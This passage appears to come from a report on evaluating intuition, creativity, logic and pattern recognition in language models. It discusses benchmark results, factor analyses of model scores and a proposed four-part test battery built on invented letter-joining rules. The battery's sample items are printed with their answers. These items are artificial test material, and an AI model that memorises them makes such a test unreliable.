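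Simple formulas often match intuitive judgement. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1954 review by Paul Meehl of about 20 studies, in which formulas predicted outcomes such as academic success more accurately than human judges in almost every case. The success of a formula on ArchitectureIQ is therefore no reason to deny that models have intuition about training, but it suggests that much of this intuition is a fixed preference for certain recipes.

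### Taste in research

Researchers often call good judgement about what to try next "taste". Tests of taste score these judgements against either what actually happens or what other people chose.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scored actual results on eight AI research problems. The test-taker only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and ran the code, which separated judgement from programming skill. If an expert needs 40 hours on a graphics processor to reach a result and a model needs 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 against the best human attempt at each problem, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Twenty-four experts took part, at least two per problem.

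This result is strong evidence of research judgement but weak evidence of intuition. The models could see the outcome of each experiment before designing the next, most used their highest reasoning setting, and none had a limit on how many tokens they could write. Under these conditions, careful analysis can save computing time, just as good hunches can. Scoring only the first experiment each test-taker proposes would come closer to testing intuition.

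*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored six models on how closely their research proposals matched people's work. The models read research papers from up to the end of 2025 and proposed new projects. The study then compared more than 90,000 proposals with papers that researchers published in 2026. On cited literature, the proposals matched the human papers only about 26% as well as the human papers matched one another. On ideas, the figure was 18%.

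This scoring would give credit to a bad idea that was fashionable but not to an excellent one that no researcher happened to pursue. The human authors also had an advantage, because someone publishing in August 2026 could respond to months of work that the models had not seen. Zhong and colleagues checked whether unmatched proposals were just ahead of their time. Experts who did not know which texts came from AI rated these proposals lowest, so the ideas seem to have been weaker and not only unusual. But the experts were only predicting success, since nobody carried out the projects.

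Citations are partly an outcome and partly a reflection of researchers' opinions. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two papers from the same field and period had more citations. Training on hundreds of thousands of such pairs raised a small model's accuracy from 58.1% to 77.3%. The model also reached 80.9% on papers from 2025, after the period covered by the training pairs, so it had not just memorised which papers were famous. This shows that practice with feedback can teach a model to predict what researchers will cite, though the most cited paper may not be the best one.

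### Solving a problem that nobody has stated

*EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) stretches the word "intuition" a long way. It gives a model a set of old documents, such as receipts, letters and notes on the backs of photographs. The model has to notice that they contain a puzzle, solve it and take the action that the documents call for. Eisner defines intuition as the success rate when the model has not been told what the question is. GPT-6 Astra scored 80.1 out of 100 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 22.0, although Opus was second best at recovering the facts.

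This is a test of logic by this report's definition. A program proves that each puzzle has exactly one solution and that every clue is necessary. A simple procedure that repeatedly applies the stated rules recovers almost all the facts, scoring 0.998 out of 1. The model has to find the problem without instructions, which is a useful ability but is unrelated to speed or the absence of steps.

The success rate depends on solving the puzzle as well as finding the problem. Eisner also gave models the same puzzles with the question stated, and the difference between the two scores better isolates the ability to find the problem. Grok 4.6 did equally well on both versions, so its low "intuition" score of 21 must come from trouble with the puzzles themselves. GPT-6 Sol scored 14 points higher when the question wasn't stated, which would be hard to explain as a lack or a surplus of intuition.

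EnigmaForge and TasteVal have so little in common that a model's result on one is little guide to its result on the other. A reader who knew only the headline scores might conclude from EnigmaForge that Claude Opus 5.5 has poor intuition and from TasteVal that its intuition is excellent. That reader would be committing the jingle fallacy, which is to assume that two tests measure the same thing because they share a label.

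### What would separate intuition from pattern recognition

Simon held that intuition is the recognition of stored patterns. If he was right, an examiner could separate it from the discovery of new rules by changing how familiar the material is. For example, the examiner could ask a model to predict the best training recipe when the recipes use an invented optimiser that works unlike any in its training data. The model should lose much of its advantage, as chess masters do when the pieces are placed randomly. If it regained this advantage after seeing a few results, it would be finding a new rule.

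There is some evidence that models rely on stored knowledge to answer ArchitectureIQ questions. Giving them ten solved examples did not reliably raise their scores. Claude Opus 5 stayed at 70%, and GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 64% to 60%. The models do not seem to have learned much from the examples, although ten may be too few for such varied questions.

Researchers can also test whether a judgement can be put into words. Ren and colleagues had a model write down rules for choosing recipes and keep those that led to right answers. Adding 20 of these rules to the prompt made GPT-4o perform almost as well as Claude Opus 5, a much newer model. At least part of what they call intuition is therefore ordinary knowledge that a model can state. Spangher and colleagues found that written criteria do not fully capture human taste, and that the part they miss tends to be larger when more people take part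 in the judgement. Giving more weight to stated criteria also made their models lose some of the preference that the criteria missed.

Ding and colleagues mention a 1991 experiment by Wilson and Schooler in which people agreed less with experts after analysing the reasons for their preferences. Examiners could adapt this for models by asking for predictions either immediately or after a written justification. If the immediate predictions were consistently better on questions with real outcomes, explicit reasoning would be a poor explanation for the advantage. Stored patterns could still explain it, and nobody has shown that intuition consists of anything more.

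### Time limits for people and token limits for models

A time limit works as a test of intuition in people because deliberate thinking is slow. A chess player with five seconds can calculate only a few moves ahead and has to rely more on recognition. The same limit would be almost meaningless for a model, since its speed depends on the hardware. On a slower processor, Bongard would need more than 36 milliseconds for the same calculation.

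A token limit is a better equivalent because it restricts written steps. But larger models usually do more computation per token, so the same limit allows them to do more work. Even with a limit of zero, a model still does all the computation that produces the first word of its answer. Jev presumably does some arithmetic during that computation, since it picks the right price for the ball.

Models also do not always stay within the limits. When Kraishan set a maximum of 1,024 reasoning tokens, DeepSeek-R1 exceeded it in 79% of its answers, and it wrote 1,188 tokens on average when the limit was zero. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens whether the limit was 1,024 or 8,192. Examiners therefore need to report how many tokens a model actually used. They should also check the visible answer for reasoning, because a model with its hidden reasoning turned off may reason there instead.

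Strict time limits can remove part of what makes expert intuition good. Klein found that fire commanders usually thought of a single plan and imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work. If it had a flaw, they changed it or moved on to the next plan. With no time for this check, they would have to act on their first idea, which is a different skill from the one they are known for.

An examiner can measure both intuition and deliberate checking by asking people and models for an immediate answer and then letting them revise it. The accuracy of the first answers measures their intuition on that kind of question, provided that the model wrote no reasoning steps and the people had no time to work through any. The change in accuracy after revision shows how much deliberate checking adds. With this method, the examiner does not have to decide how many tokens are equivalent to a second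 of human thought.

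## Whether the scores of AI systems separate into distinct abilities

If pattern recognition, logic, creativity and intuition are separate capacities, a model's score on one should poorly predict its scores on the others. Researchers usually test this with factor analysis. Most factor analyses of language models have found that models that score well on one test tend to score well on others. This is weaker evidence for a single ability than it seems, because larger models tend to do better at nearly everything.

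### From a table of scores to a number of factors

A factor analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. The researcher rescales every column to a variance of 1, so that tests with more spread-out scores don't count for more, and computes the correlation between each pair of columns. Four tests give six correlations, and 19 tests give 171.

A computer then looks for the weighted sum of the tests that spreads the models out as much as possible, with squared weights that add up to 1. The variance of this sum is the first eigenvalue. The second eigenvalue is the variance of the best sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Together they add up to the number of tests, so dividing an eigenvalue by that number gives its share of the total variance. These are three possible results for two tests of pattern recognition and two of logic:

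| Correlations | Eigenvalues | Share of the first |
|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 25% |
| 0.6 within each capacity, 0 between them | 1.6, 1.6, 0.4, 0.4 | 40% |
| All 0.6 | 2.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 70% |

Two large eigenvalues appear when the capacities vary separately, and only one when all the tests agree equally.

Some studies stop at this point, which is called principal component analysis. Factor analysis proper also allows for whatever is peculiar to each test. With a single factor, the equation is

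score = loading × factor + remainder

where the loading shows how strongly the test depends on the factor. Some researchers report a factor's share of all the variance and others its share of the variance that the tests have in common, so percentages from different studies are only roughly comparable.

The researcher also has to decide how many factors to keep. An old rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, because such a factor accounts for more variance than a single test. This often keeps too many, since chance correlations push some eigenvalues above 1. Parallel analysis, a stricter method, shuffles each test's scores across the models thousands of times, which destroys any real relation between the tests. It keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds the corresponding one in at least 95% of the shuffled datasets. When Krakauer analysed nine models on six benchmarks, the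 second eigenvalue was 1.49, enough for a second factor under the old rule. But the threshold from parallel analysis was 1.92, so that method kept only one factor.

### Studies that found one dominant factor

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, tried to fit the CHC model of human abilities to the scores of AI systems. According to Kearns, they started with 3,862 language models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They then grouped the tests under CHC abilities such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit. The scores did fit a structure with a general factor, which accounted for about 66% of the variance, and a smaller factor that combined reading and writing with specialised knowledge.

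Later studies found larger shares. Krakauer reported 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor. It accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

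*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), an earlier and much smaller study of 29 models and 27 tasks, found three factors, named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Tasks labelled as inductive reasoning fell under reasoning, while two labelled as deductive fell under comprehension. This is weak evidence of a split between pattern recognition and logic, because one of the "inductive" tasks was BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. The statistical fit was also poor, as one would expect with so few models, and comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size.

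### Four separate skills that look like one

Imagine a developer who builds every model out of four separate programs, one each for pattern recognition, logic, creativity and intuition. The programs share no parts, but a larger model gets a larger version of all four. Each test score is then

score = scale + noise

where scale is the same for all four of a model's scores, and the noise is independent for each. Suppose that scale has a variance of 4 across models and the noise has a variance of 1. Each score has a variance of 5, and any two scores share only the 4 that comes from scale, so every correlation is 4/5 = 0.8.

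When every pair of p tests correlates at r, the first eigenvalue is 1 + (p − 1)r. With four tests and r = 0.8, it is 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.4, and the other three are 0.2 each. One factor therefore explains 3.4/4 = 85% of the variance, about as much as in the real studies, although the four programs have nothing in common except their size. Among models of the same size, all the correlations would be zero.

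Another developer's models might instead have one general problem solver, which improves with scale and handles all four tests. If its quality depends only on scale, the scores could show exactly the same correlations, and these would also vanish among models of the same size. Controlling for size can therefore hide a real general ability. To tell the two designs apart, a researcher would need a selective manipulation, such as training a model only on logic.

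### Removing the effect of size

Kearns tried to separate size from ability using 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult multiple-choice questions. Scores on the tasks had an average correlation of 0.64. Kearns fitted a curve for each task that predicted scores from the number of parameters, then correlated the part of the scores that the curves did not explain. The average correlation fell to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% of the total variance to 49%.

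Model size therefore explains part of the agreement between tasks but leaves much of it unexplained. Scale in a broader sense may explain some of the rest, because two models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in the amount of text and computing power used to train them.

A second analysis leads Kearns to the stronger conclusion that the general factor is an illusion, best explained as a stand-in for the size of the AI systems. In an ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. In a new model, in which size influences several abilities and these abilities influence the scores, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

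However, the new model also rescaled the scores so that gains near the top count for more. Leaving aside an adjustment for guessing, a rise from 90% to 95% counts about as much as one from 50% to 68%. Kearns fitted another version with the rescaling but without size, and its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. The rescaling evidently broke up the dominant factor, and adding size made almost no difference.

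The three factors also do not correspond to pattern recognition, creativity, intuition and logic. The first covers simple counting and parsing, and the third covers problems that require keeping track of several steps. The second combines logical deduction with detecting sarcasm and judging causes, which Kearns describes as needing "semantic intuition". Scores on the first factor start to rise in fairly small models, while the third appears mostly in the largest. The factors may therefore partly reflect how large a model has to be to do the tasks, which is closer to a difference in difficulty than in kind.

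Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, reached a different conclusion using over 4,000 models from the same leaderboard. They compared six possible structures and favoured one with a general factor plus a specific factor for each of six benchmarks. They call the general factor "real and stable", meaning it appears whichever questions they sample. It also rises strongly with model size, so it could mostly reflect scale even though it is stable.

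Flexible factor models could still fit well when the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random. A factor model's good fit is therefore weak evidence that its factors correspond to the abilities the benchmarks are named after.

### Whether the general factor is shrinking

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose and then fell as developers began to specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer acknowledges that the second figure cannot be tested statistically. With so few models, the first component would account for at least half of the variance on average by chance, even if the four tests were unrelated.

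A comparison of two groups of seven models gives somewhat better evidence. On five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92% in the first group to 77% in the second, which contains models from April to September 2024. Krakauer sees this as real divergence between models, but the share could also fall if the models had become more alike in scale. In the invented example, reducing the variance of scale from 4 to 1 lowers every correlation to 0.5 and the first component's share to 62.5%, even though the four programs are as separate as before.

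Ceiling effects can have a similar result, and the average score rose from 59% to 80% between Krakauer's two groups. Krakauer also found a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and MMLU-Pro, and suggests that programming and difficult general knowledge are nearly independent. But MMLU-Pro dates from 2024, when leading models already scored very high on HumanEval. The correlation may therefore be low mainly because HumanEval could no longer distinguish between the models.

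Krakauer also removed the general component and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, which Krakauer reads as a sign of trade-offs between abilities. But removing the general component would produce a negative average even without trade-offs, because it leaves roughly the difference between each score and the model's own average, and scores above that average have to be balanced by others below it. With five tests that depend equally on the general component and have equal noise, the remaining correlations would average −1/(5 − 1) = −0.25.

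Scores on competition mathematics correlated with scores on advanced science questions (0.59), and scores on school arithmetic with scores on programming (0.53). This may reflect a difference between hard reasoning and routine execution, but parallel analysis did not support a second factor.

### Related models and shared training goals

Factor analysis treats each AI model as an independent subject, but many models are slightly altered copies of one another. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, examined 1,000 models from a public leaderboard. Only 869 were distinct, and these came from 50 combinations of model family and size. A correlation of 0.35 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.29 to 0.40 with 1,000 independent models, but about 0.08 to 0.57 with 50. The true uncertainty lies between the two, because altered copies add some information.

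Even a reliable separation may be too small to matter for most purposes. Paquin and Jain estimated that ability on MMLU's science and mathematics questions correlates at 0.965 with ability on its other questions. They found the two abilities statistically distinguishable, but each accounts for 93% of the variance in the other. Still, choosing the top 50 models by total score would miss about 22% of the top 50 in science and mathematics.

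Training models to do well on particular benchmarks can make abilities look more or less separate than they are. A company that works on all the popular benchmarks will raise those scores together and strengthen the general factor. One that concentrates on programming will make programming look like a separate ability. Hardy and colleagues found that who submitted a model accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores, compared with 4% for its architecture. They attribute this partly to differences in training data and methods that the leaderboard does not record.

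Training can also make scores diverge. In the same study, models tuned to follow instructions did much better on the factor specific to an instruction-following benchmark, but tended to do worse on the one specific to MuSR, a test of "soft reasoning". The decline on the MuSR factor was less consistent, and the models also differed in other ways. If an experiment confirmed this pattern, it would be better evidence of separate abilities than a second eigenvalue.

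### Looking for what the general factor misses

Haznitrama and colleagues suspected that standard benchmarks overlap too much to reveal basic abilities. They gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology: Raven's matrices, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, and a search for tokens hidden in boxes. The models' combined scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their averages on 11 standard benchmarks, so the models ranked in much the same order on both.

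The picture version of Raven's matrices seemed to be an exception, correlating at 0.09 with the benchmark average but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2. Haznitrama and colleagues take this as a sign of an abstract visual reasoning ability that standard benchmarks often miss. If this result holds up, it would be the best evidence in these studies that finding patterns is separate from general performance.

The correlation of 0.09 is uncertain because it comes from only ten models, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.68. Only six models had ARC-AGI-2 scores. The researchers also turned off reasoning for two of the ten models on Raven's matrices, because long reasoning used up their output limits. This alone could have changed the order of the models. The pictures came from RAVEN, the collection whose wrong options can give away the answer, and models did worse with pictures than with text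 on all three tests. The low correlation may therefore reflect differences in vision more than in the ability to find rules.

The answer format affected the text version too. These are the percentages that three models got right on the same matrices:

| Model | Multiple choice | Own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 69.0 | 55.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0 | 38.5 |
| GPT-5 | 54.0 | 60.5 |

GPT-5 ranked last of the three systems when it had to choose an answer and first when it had to produce one. Researchers who included only one of these formats in a factor analysis would attribute its ranking to fluid reasoning and miss the effect of the format.

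A broader set of tests can produce more factors. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, ran 60 models on 44 tasks and kept eight factors, including long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning. They report that the structure held up when they changed the set of tasks or models. But they chose the number of factors partly by keeping those with eigenvalues above 1. With 60 models and 44 unrelated tests, chance would produce more than a dozen eigenvalues above 1. They do not claim that eight is the only correct number.

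Language models suggested names for these factors based on the tasks with the highest loadings. Some of the groupings are surprising. For example, the factor named "precision and fidelity" includes both solving mathematics problems and writing faithful summaries. The name is a reasonable guess about what these tasks have in common, but the analysis does not test it.

### What the data can show about the four capacities

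No published study seems to have tested the same models on all four capacities and analysed the scores together. Factor analysis can find only abilities that the tests cover, and most of the batteries analysed this way consist of tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and reading. The lack of a creativity or intuition factor in these results is therefore not evidence that such abilities do not exist.

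The creativity studies come closest to testing whether these abilities are separate, since Beaty et al. and Hou et al. both compared creativity scores with reasoning scores. But a single test of fluid reasoning, such as the letter strings Beaty et al. used, is not enough to distinguish a separate factor from the peculiarities of that test. None of these analyses includes tests that come closer to expert intuition, such as predicting which training recipe will work best.

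The existing results are evidence that the abilities of language models are related. Across the studies by Burnell, Hao and colleagues, Ilić and Gignac, Krakauer, and Kearns, the average correlation between tests ranged from 0.56 to 0.82. A model that does well at mathematics is therefore likely to do well on a reading test, at least when the models being compared differ greatly in size.

Whether logic and creativity separate among models of similar size is still unknown. Beaty and colleagues found that creativity correlated with a general index of ability (0.77) and with model size (0.69). If the correlation between the general index and size is also 0.69, creativity and the index would still correlate at roughly 0.56 after removing the effect of size. Size alone would then not explain the relationship, but many models could still be clearly better at one than at the other.

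## A worked design for a four-part battery

A battery has to use the same subject matter in all four tests to compare the capacities fairly. A logic test about syllogisms and an intuition test about neural networks differ in the knowledge they require as well as the capacity they measure. One solution is to invent a small system of symbols and rules and build all four tests from it. The battery below is an illustration that nobody has run, and another designer could reasonably choose different numbers.

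The system consists of rows of the letters K, T and X, which have no meaning. A move joins two neighbouring letters into one. Only three pairs can join, and only in this order:

- K T becomes X
- T T becomes K
- X K becomes T

If several pairs can join, any of them may go first. The process stops when only one letter remains or no pair can join. For example, K T K becomes X K and then T. K X cannot join because there is no rule for K followed by X. A program draws new rules of this type for every round of testing, so that no participant, human or AI, can have seen the items before.

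### Pattern recognition: finding a hidden rule

In the first part, stuck rows change according to a fourth rule, which the participant has to find from examples:

- K X becomes X K
- T X X becomes X X T
- K X T becomes X T K
- X T X becomes T X X

The question is what T K X X becomes. The answer is K X X T, because the first letter of a stuck row moves to the end.

Without the fourth example, the rule could also be to put the letters in reverse alphabetical order, which fits the first three examples and gives the answer X X T K. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) criticises earlier tests for not checking whether the examples identify a single rule. A program can check this by trying every rule up to a certain complexity, although it will miss any rule that its language cannot express.

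*HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tests models with a text game in which the player reads about past fights and infers which weapon will defeat a new guardian. The researchers made sure these examples were sufficient for the inference. On one type of task, models' success rate tracked the chance of getting the right weapon by picking one mentioned in the examples, so the models were probably copying. *MIRAGE* (2024) found that models also lean on examples that resemble the new case. For these reasons, the row in the question is longer than any example, and the answer does not appear in the examples.

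### Logic: what must, may or cannot happen

In the second part, the participant knows the three joining rules and has to say whether a given row must, may or cannot end as a particular letter. For K T T T and the letter T, the answer is "may". Joining the first pair gives X T T, then X K, then T. Joining the middle pair gives K K T and then K X, which is stuck. The same row cannot end as X, and X T T must end as T.

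Each of the three answers should be right equally often. Participants may not run code, because a short program could try every order of joining, and the score would then measure programming.

### Creativity: inventing a rule

Asking participants to write many rows that can end as T would be a poor test of creativity, because they can produce such rows without limit by running the joining rules backwards. For example, T comes from X K, which comes from K T K, and so on.

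Xie, Ye and Zhang (2026), in *ALPS*, argue that a creativity test should have objective marking, an unlimited supply of new problems and no such general procedure. In their test, the solver receives an equation and must either prove that only a trivial structure satisfies it or construct an infinite structure that does. The strongest model they tested solved 14% of the problems on the proof side and none on the construction side. This looks like a gap between logic and creativity within one formal system, though constructing a structure may just be harder.

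A better task for the battery is to invent rules. The participant proposes up to 20 rules, each of which must on its own let the stuck row K X shrink to a single letter within ten steps, but not let K K do so. Here are four attempts:

| Proposed rule | K X | K K | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| K X becomes T | T | Stuck | Yes |
| A stuck row reverses | X K, then T | Never shrinks | Yes |
| A stuck row adds a copy of its first letter at the end | K X K, then K T, then X | Only grows | Yes |
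| A stuck row loses its first letter | X | K | No |

The third rule is the most surprising, because it makes the row longer so that it can shrink.

A program can check whether a rule is valid, but deciding which rules differ in kind is harder. Xie and colleagues merge problems that are logically equivalent, which reduced 262 of their equations to 195. Similarly, two proposed rules can count as one if they have the same effect on all 1,092 possible rows of up to six letters. The examiner can then group the remaining rules by whether they join, reorder, add or remove letters, and give more credit for kinds that few participants propose. A human would need to judge any rule that fits none of these groups, and that rule might be the most creative.

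*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) scores creativity as the share of a model's answers that are coherent, original and unique. This rewards caution, because someone who offers one safe rule gets 100%, while someone who finds six good rules in 20 attempts gets 30%. Counting the different kinds of valid rule avoids this problem.

### Intuition: judging which row will shrink further

The last part uses newly drawn joining rules that the participant does not know. In each practice round, the participant sees two rows of about 30 letters and predicts which will shrink further. A program then joins pairs of letters at random, repeats this 1,000 times for each row, and reveals only which row ended up shorter on average. After 300 rounds, the participant judges 100 new pairs of rows immediately and without feedback. This provides, on a very small scale, the regular environment and practice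 that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for expert intuition.

A shortened item, using the joining rules from the other parts, might show these rows:

- A: T T K T X K T T
- B: K K X T K X X T

A is the right answer. The participant must not know the rules, because anyone who does can see that no pair in B can join.

In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave people and models the rules of 121 board games, most of them new, and asked them to predict the likely outcome before anyone had played. For 78 games, the researchers could estimate the result of perfect play. GPT-4's answers explained 31% of the variation in those results when it answered directly and 38% when it wrote out its reasoning. GPT-5, a reasoning model, reached 82%, and people reached 62%. A system can therefore judge a game from its rules largely by reasoning. Even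 human beginners seem to imagine a few moves, according to *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025).

Asking participants to choose between two rows also avoids a problem with yes-or-no questions, which let them reject every item. Ma and Xu (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, gave models example sentences in an artificial language and asked whether new ones were grammatical. OpenAI's o3-mini rejected nearly all the new sentences, often because they did not exactly match one it had seen. Yet it could correct almost every faulty sentence.

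Participants may still find a rule, such as "rows with many T T pairs shrink well", and apply it consciously. To check for this, the examiner can have them bet on each judgement. The *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) describe an experiment by Persaud and colleagues in which people recognised strings from an artificial grammar more accurately than chance would predict, but bet badly until they learned the rules. Good judgements with poor bets would suggest knowledge that the participant cannot fully use. A participant who dislikes risk could also bet poorly, so the examiner should measure risk aversion separately.

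### Controls

Each part needs a change that should affect its own score much more than the others:

| Change | Expected effect | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| State the hidden rule | Pattern score rises | Finding a rule from applying it |
| Remove the decisive example | Pattern score falls | Finding a rule from guessing |
| Turn reasoning off | Logic score falls most | Derivation from quick judgement |
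| Offer ready-made rules to check | Creativity score rises | Inventing a rule from checking one |
| Change the joining rules after practice | Intuition score falls to chance | Learned cues from general skill |

*Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) recommends the first of these changes for tests about language. If a model gets 50% of items right when it has to find the rule and 95% when it is told the rule, its difficulty is in finding the rule. If being told the rule raises its score only to 55%, it has trouble applying the rule. Asking the model to state the rule is also useful, but it can't replace this comparison, because *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) suggests that putting a rule into words can lose important details.

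Turning reasoning off also tests whether the intuition part measures intuition. If intuition scores fall as steeply as logic scores, participants have probably been using reasoning to answer the intuition questions.

Longer rows of letters are harder to remember in every part of the battery. The examiner can measure this effect by asking participants to copy rows of different lengths. A model that makes mistakes when copying 30 letters will do badly at judging them, however good its intuition is.

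Because all four parts use the same letters, a model that handles rows of letters badly will lose points in every part, and the capacities will look related. Marking can also make them look related. In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026), two supposedly different measures correlated at 0.93, largely because both depended on the same step for extracting answers. The examiner should therefore record unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.

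Each part also needs a second format. Renaming the letters would hardly be enough, because Zheng and colleagues got almost the same results with made-up and meaningful names. Having models act in the game instead of answering questions made more difference. On tasks about the right sequence of steps, GPT-5.4-mini scored 27 points lower when it had to act, while Qwen3.5-27B scored 11 points higher. Part of Qwen's gain may come from the scoring, because the game allowed several attempts and gave partial credit for later ones.

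The second format could therefore be a game with only one attempt per item:

- For pattern recognition, the player moves the letters of a stuck row.
- For logic, the player has to reach or avoid a certain final letter by choosing which pairs to join, or declare this impossible.
- For creativity, the player builds rules from blocks.
- For intuition, the player picks one of two rows to play with.

People should do the same tasks as the AI systems, with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues recommend a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Zheng and colleagues tested only seven people and call their human results indicative rather than definitive.

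### Deciding in advance what the results would mean

The four parts in two formats give eight scores per system, enough for the matrix that Campbell and Fiske proposed. The examiner should publish the decision rules before testing begins, because almost any table of correlations can be made to fit a story afterwards. These rules apply to correlations corrected for unreliability, among systems of similar size:

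| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Each part correlates with itself across formats at least 0.20 more strongly than with any other part, and each control mainly affects its own part | Four capacities |
| Two parts correlate at 0.90 or more across formats, and their controls affect both about equally | These two are one capacity |
| Different parts in the same format correlate more strongly than the same part in different formats | Mostly a format effect |
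| Anything else | Undecided |

The 95% intervals must also support the conclusion. The controls are needed because two separate abilities can correlate strongly if developers improve both at once.

Pattern recognition and logic could plausibly turn out to be one capacity, because both count as fluid reasoning in the CHC model. So could pattern recognition and intuition. If those two turned out to be separate, Simon could still be right that intuition is recognition, because the pattern recognition part tests the discovery of new rules and the intuition part tests the use of learned cues.

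### How many systems, and how hard the items should be

Suppose scores on the same part correlate at 0.75 across formats and scores on different parts correlate at 0.55. A study would need about 130 independent systems to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, according to a rough calculation that treats the two correlations as coming from separate samples. With 25 models, as in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, the chance would be only about 20%.

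There may not be 130 independent systems of similar size, since altered copies of one model, or one model run at several reasoning settings, add little independent evidence. The analysis should treat each model family as a single unit, which will often make the result inconclusive.

The controls are more practical because they need many items rather than many models. With 1,000 items in each condition, the margin of error for a change in one model's score is at most about 4 points. A study of ten unrelated models could therefore show quite reliably whether stating the hidden rule affects only the pattern score in those models, although ten models are too few to estimate correlations with much precision.

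The sample items are almost certainly too easy for the best models of late 2026. To prevent a ceiling effect, the examiner can use a staircase, a procedure that makes items harder after right answers and easier after wrong ones. The score is then the difficulty at which the participant's accuracy is halfway between chance and perfect, which is 75% with two options and 67% with three. Longer rows would mainly test memory, so it would be better to make items harder with more complicated hidden rules, more joining rules, more conditions for an invented rule to meet, and pairs of rows with more similar outcomes.

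### What the battery would miss

Three hundred practice rounds are not comparable to a nurse's years on a ward. Experts learn many kinds of cues from cases that matter to them, and they learn which situations to distrust.

The creativity part resembles Boden's transformational creativity in letting participants change the rules, but the examiner has already set the goal and the criteria for success. When mathematicians dropped one of Euclid's axioms, they also had to recognise that the result was worth studying. Nobody has a reason to care whether K X shrinks, and nothing in the battery tests whether participants can recognise a result worth studying.

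Even a clear result would apply only to rows of letters. Confirming that the four capacities are separate would require at least one more battery built from different material, such as shapes or sounds.

### The cognitive decathlon and later batteries

The best-known earlier attempt to build such a battery from theory is the cognitive decathlon, which the psychologist Shane Mueller and colleagues designed for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Mueller's *Is the Turing Test Still Relevant?* describes about 20 tasks in six groups: vision, search and navigation, manual control, knowledge, language, and simple movement. The target was a two-year-old child's performance. An agent first had to be competent at the tasks, and later had to show the same broad patterns of success and error as people.

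DARPA did not fund the later phases of the programme, so the decathlon never served its purpose. Mueller (2010) later released many of the tasks in PEBL, software for running psychology experiments.

In *Refining the Cognitive Decathlon*, Simpson and Twardy compared the tasks with the CHC model. By their classification, 14 of the 23 tasks involved visual processing, but only two involved fluid reasoning, and both of those also drew on several other abilities. They considered fluid reasoning perhaps the hardest gap to fill. They recommended that each task measure as few abilities as possible and that at least two different kinds of task cover each broad ability.

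The battery of letter rows follows the first recommendation better than the second. Its two formats present the same kind of problem, so they are not two different tests of logic or creativity. The decathlon covered far more abilities, including movement and language learning, but mixed them in ways that would make a failure hard to explain.

In 2026, Google DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for tests of five faculties from its framework: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The winner of the executive functions track explains in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* that a good test game should be simple to learn and have one clear winning strategy that corresponds to the ability being tested. In one of the winning games, the player gathers resources or builds a farm, and the goal changes halfway through. Claude Haiku recognised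 that continuing with its farm had been a mistake, but decided to finish it anyway. The designer acknowledges that the games don't closely resemble real work or show that results hold when the prompt changes.

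## What a battery can show about general intelligence

Suppose an AI system does well on all four parts of a battery like the one with rows of letters. Anyone who concludes that it is generally intelligent needs an argument with roughly three steps:

1. General intelligence consists of pattern recognition, logic, creativity and intuition.
2. The tests measure these capacities.
3. A system that scores high on all of them is generally intelligent.

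The three-step argument is at least explicit enough to check, whereas public claims of artificial general intelligence (AGI) often come without one. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era". As AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, neither gave a definition, test or threshold, and no test of AGI is generally accepted. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported in October that independent researchers attributed the model's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation.

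### Whether intelligence is a set of capacities

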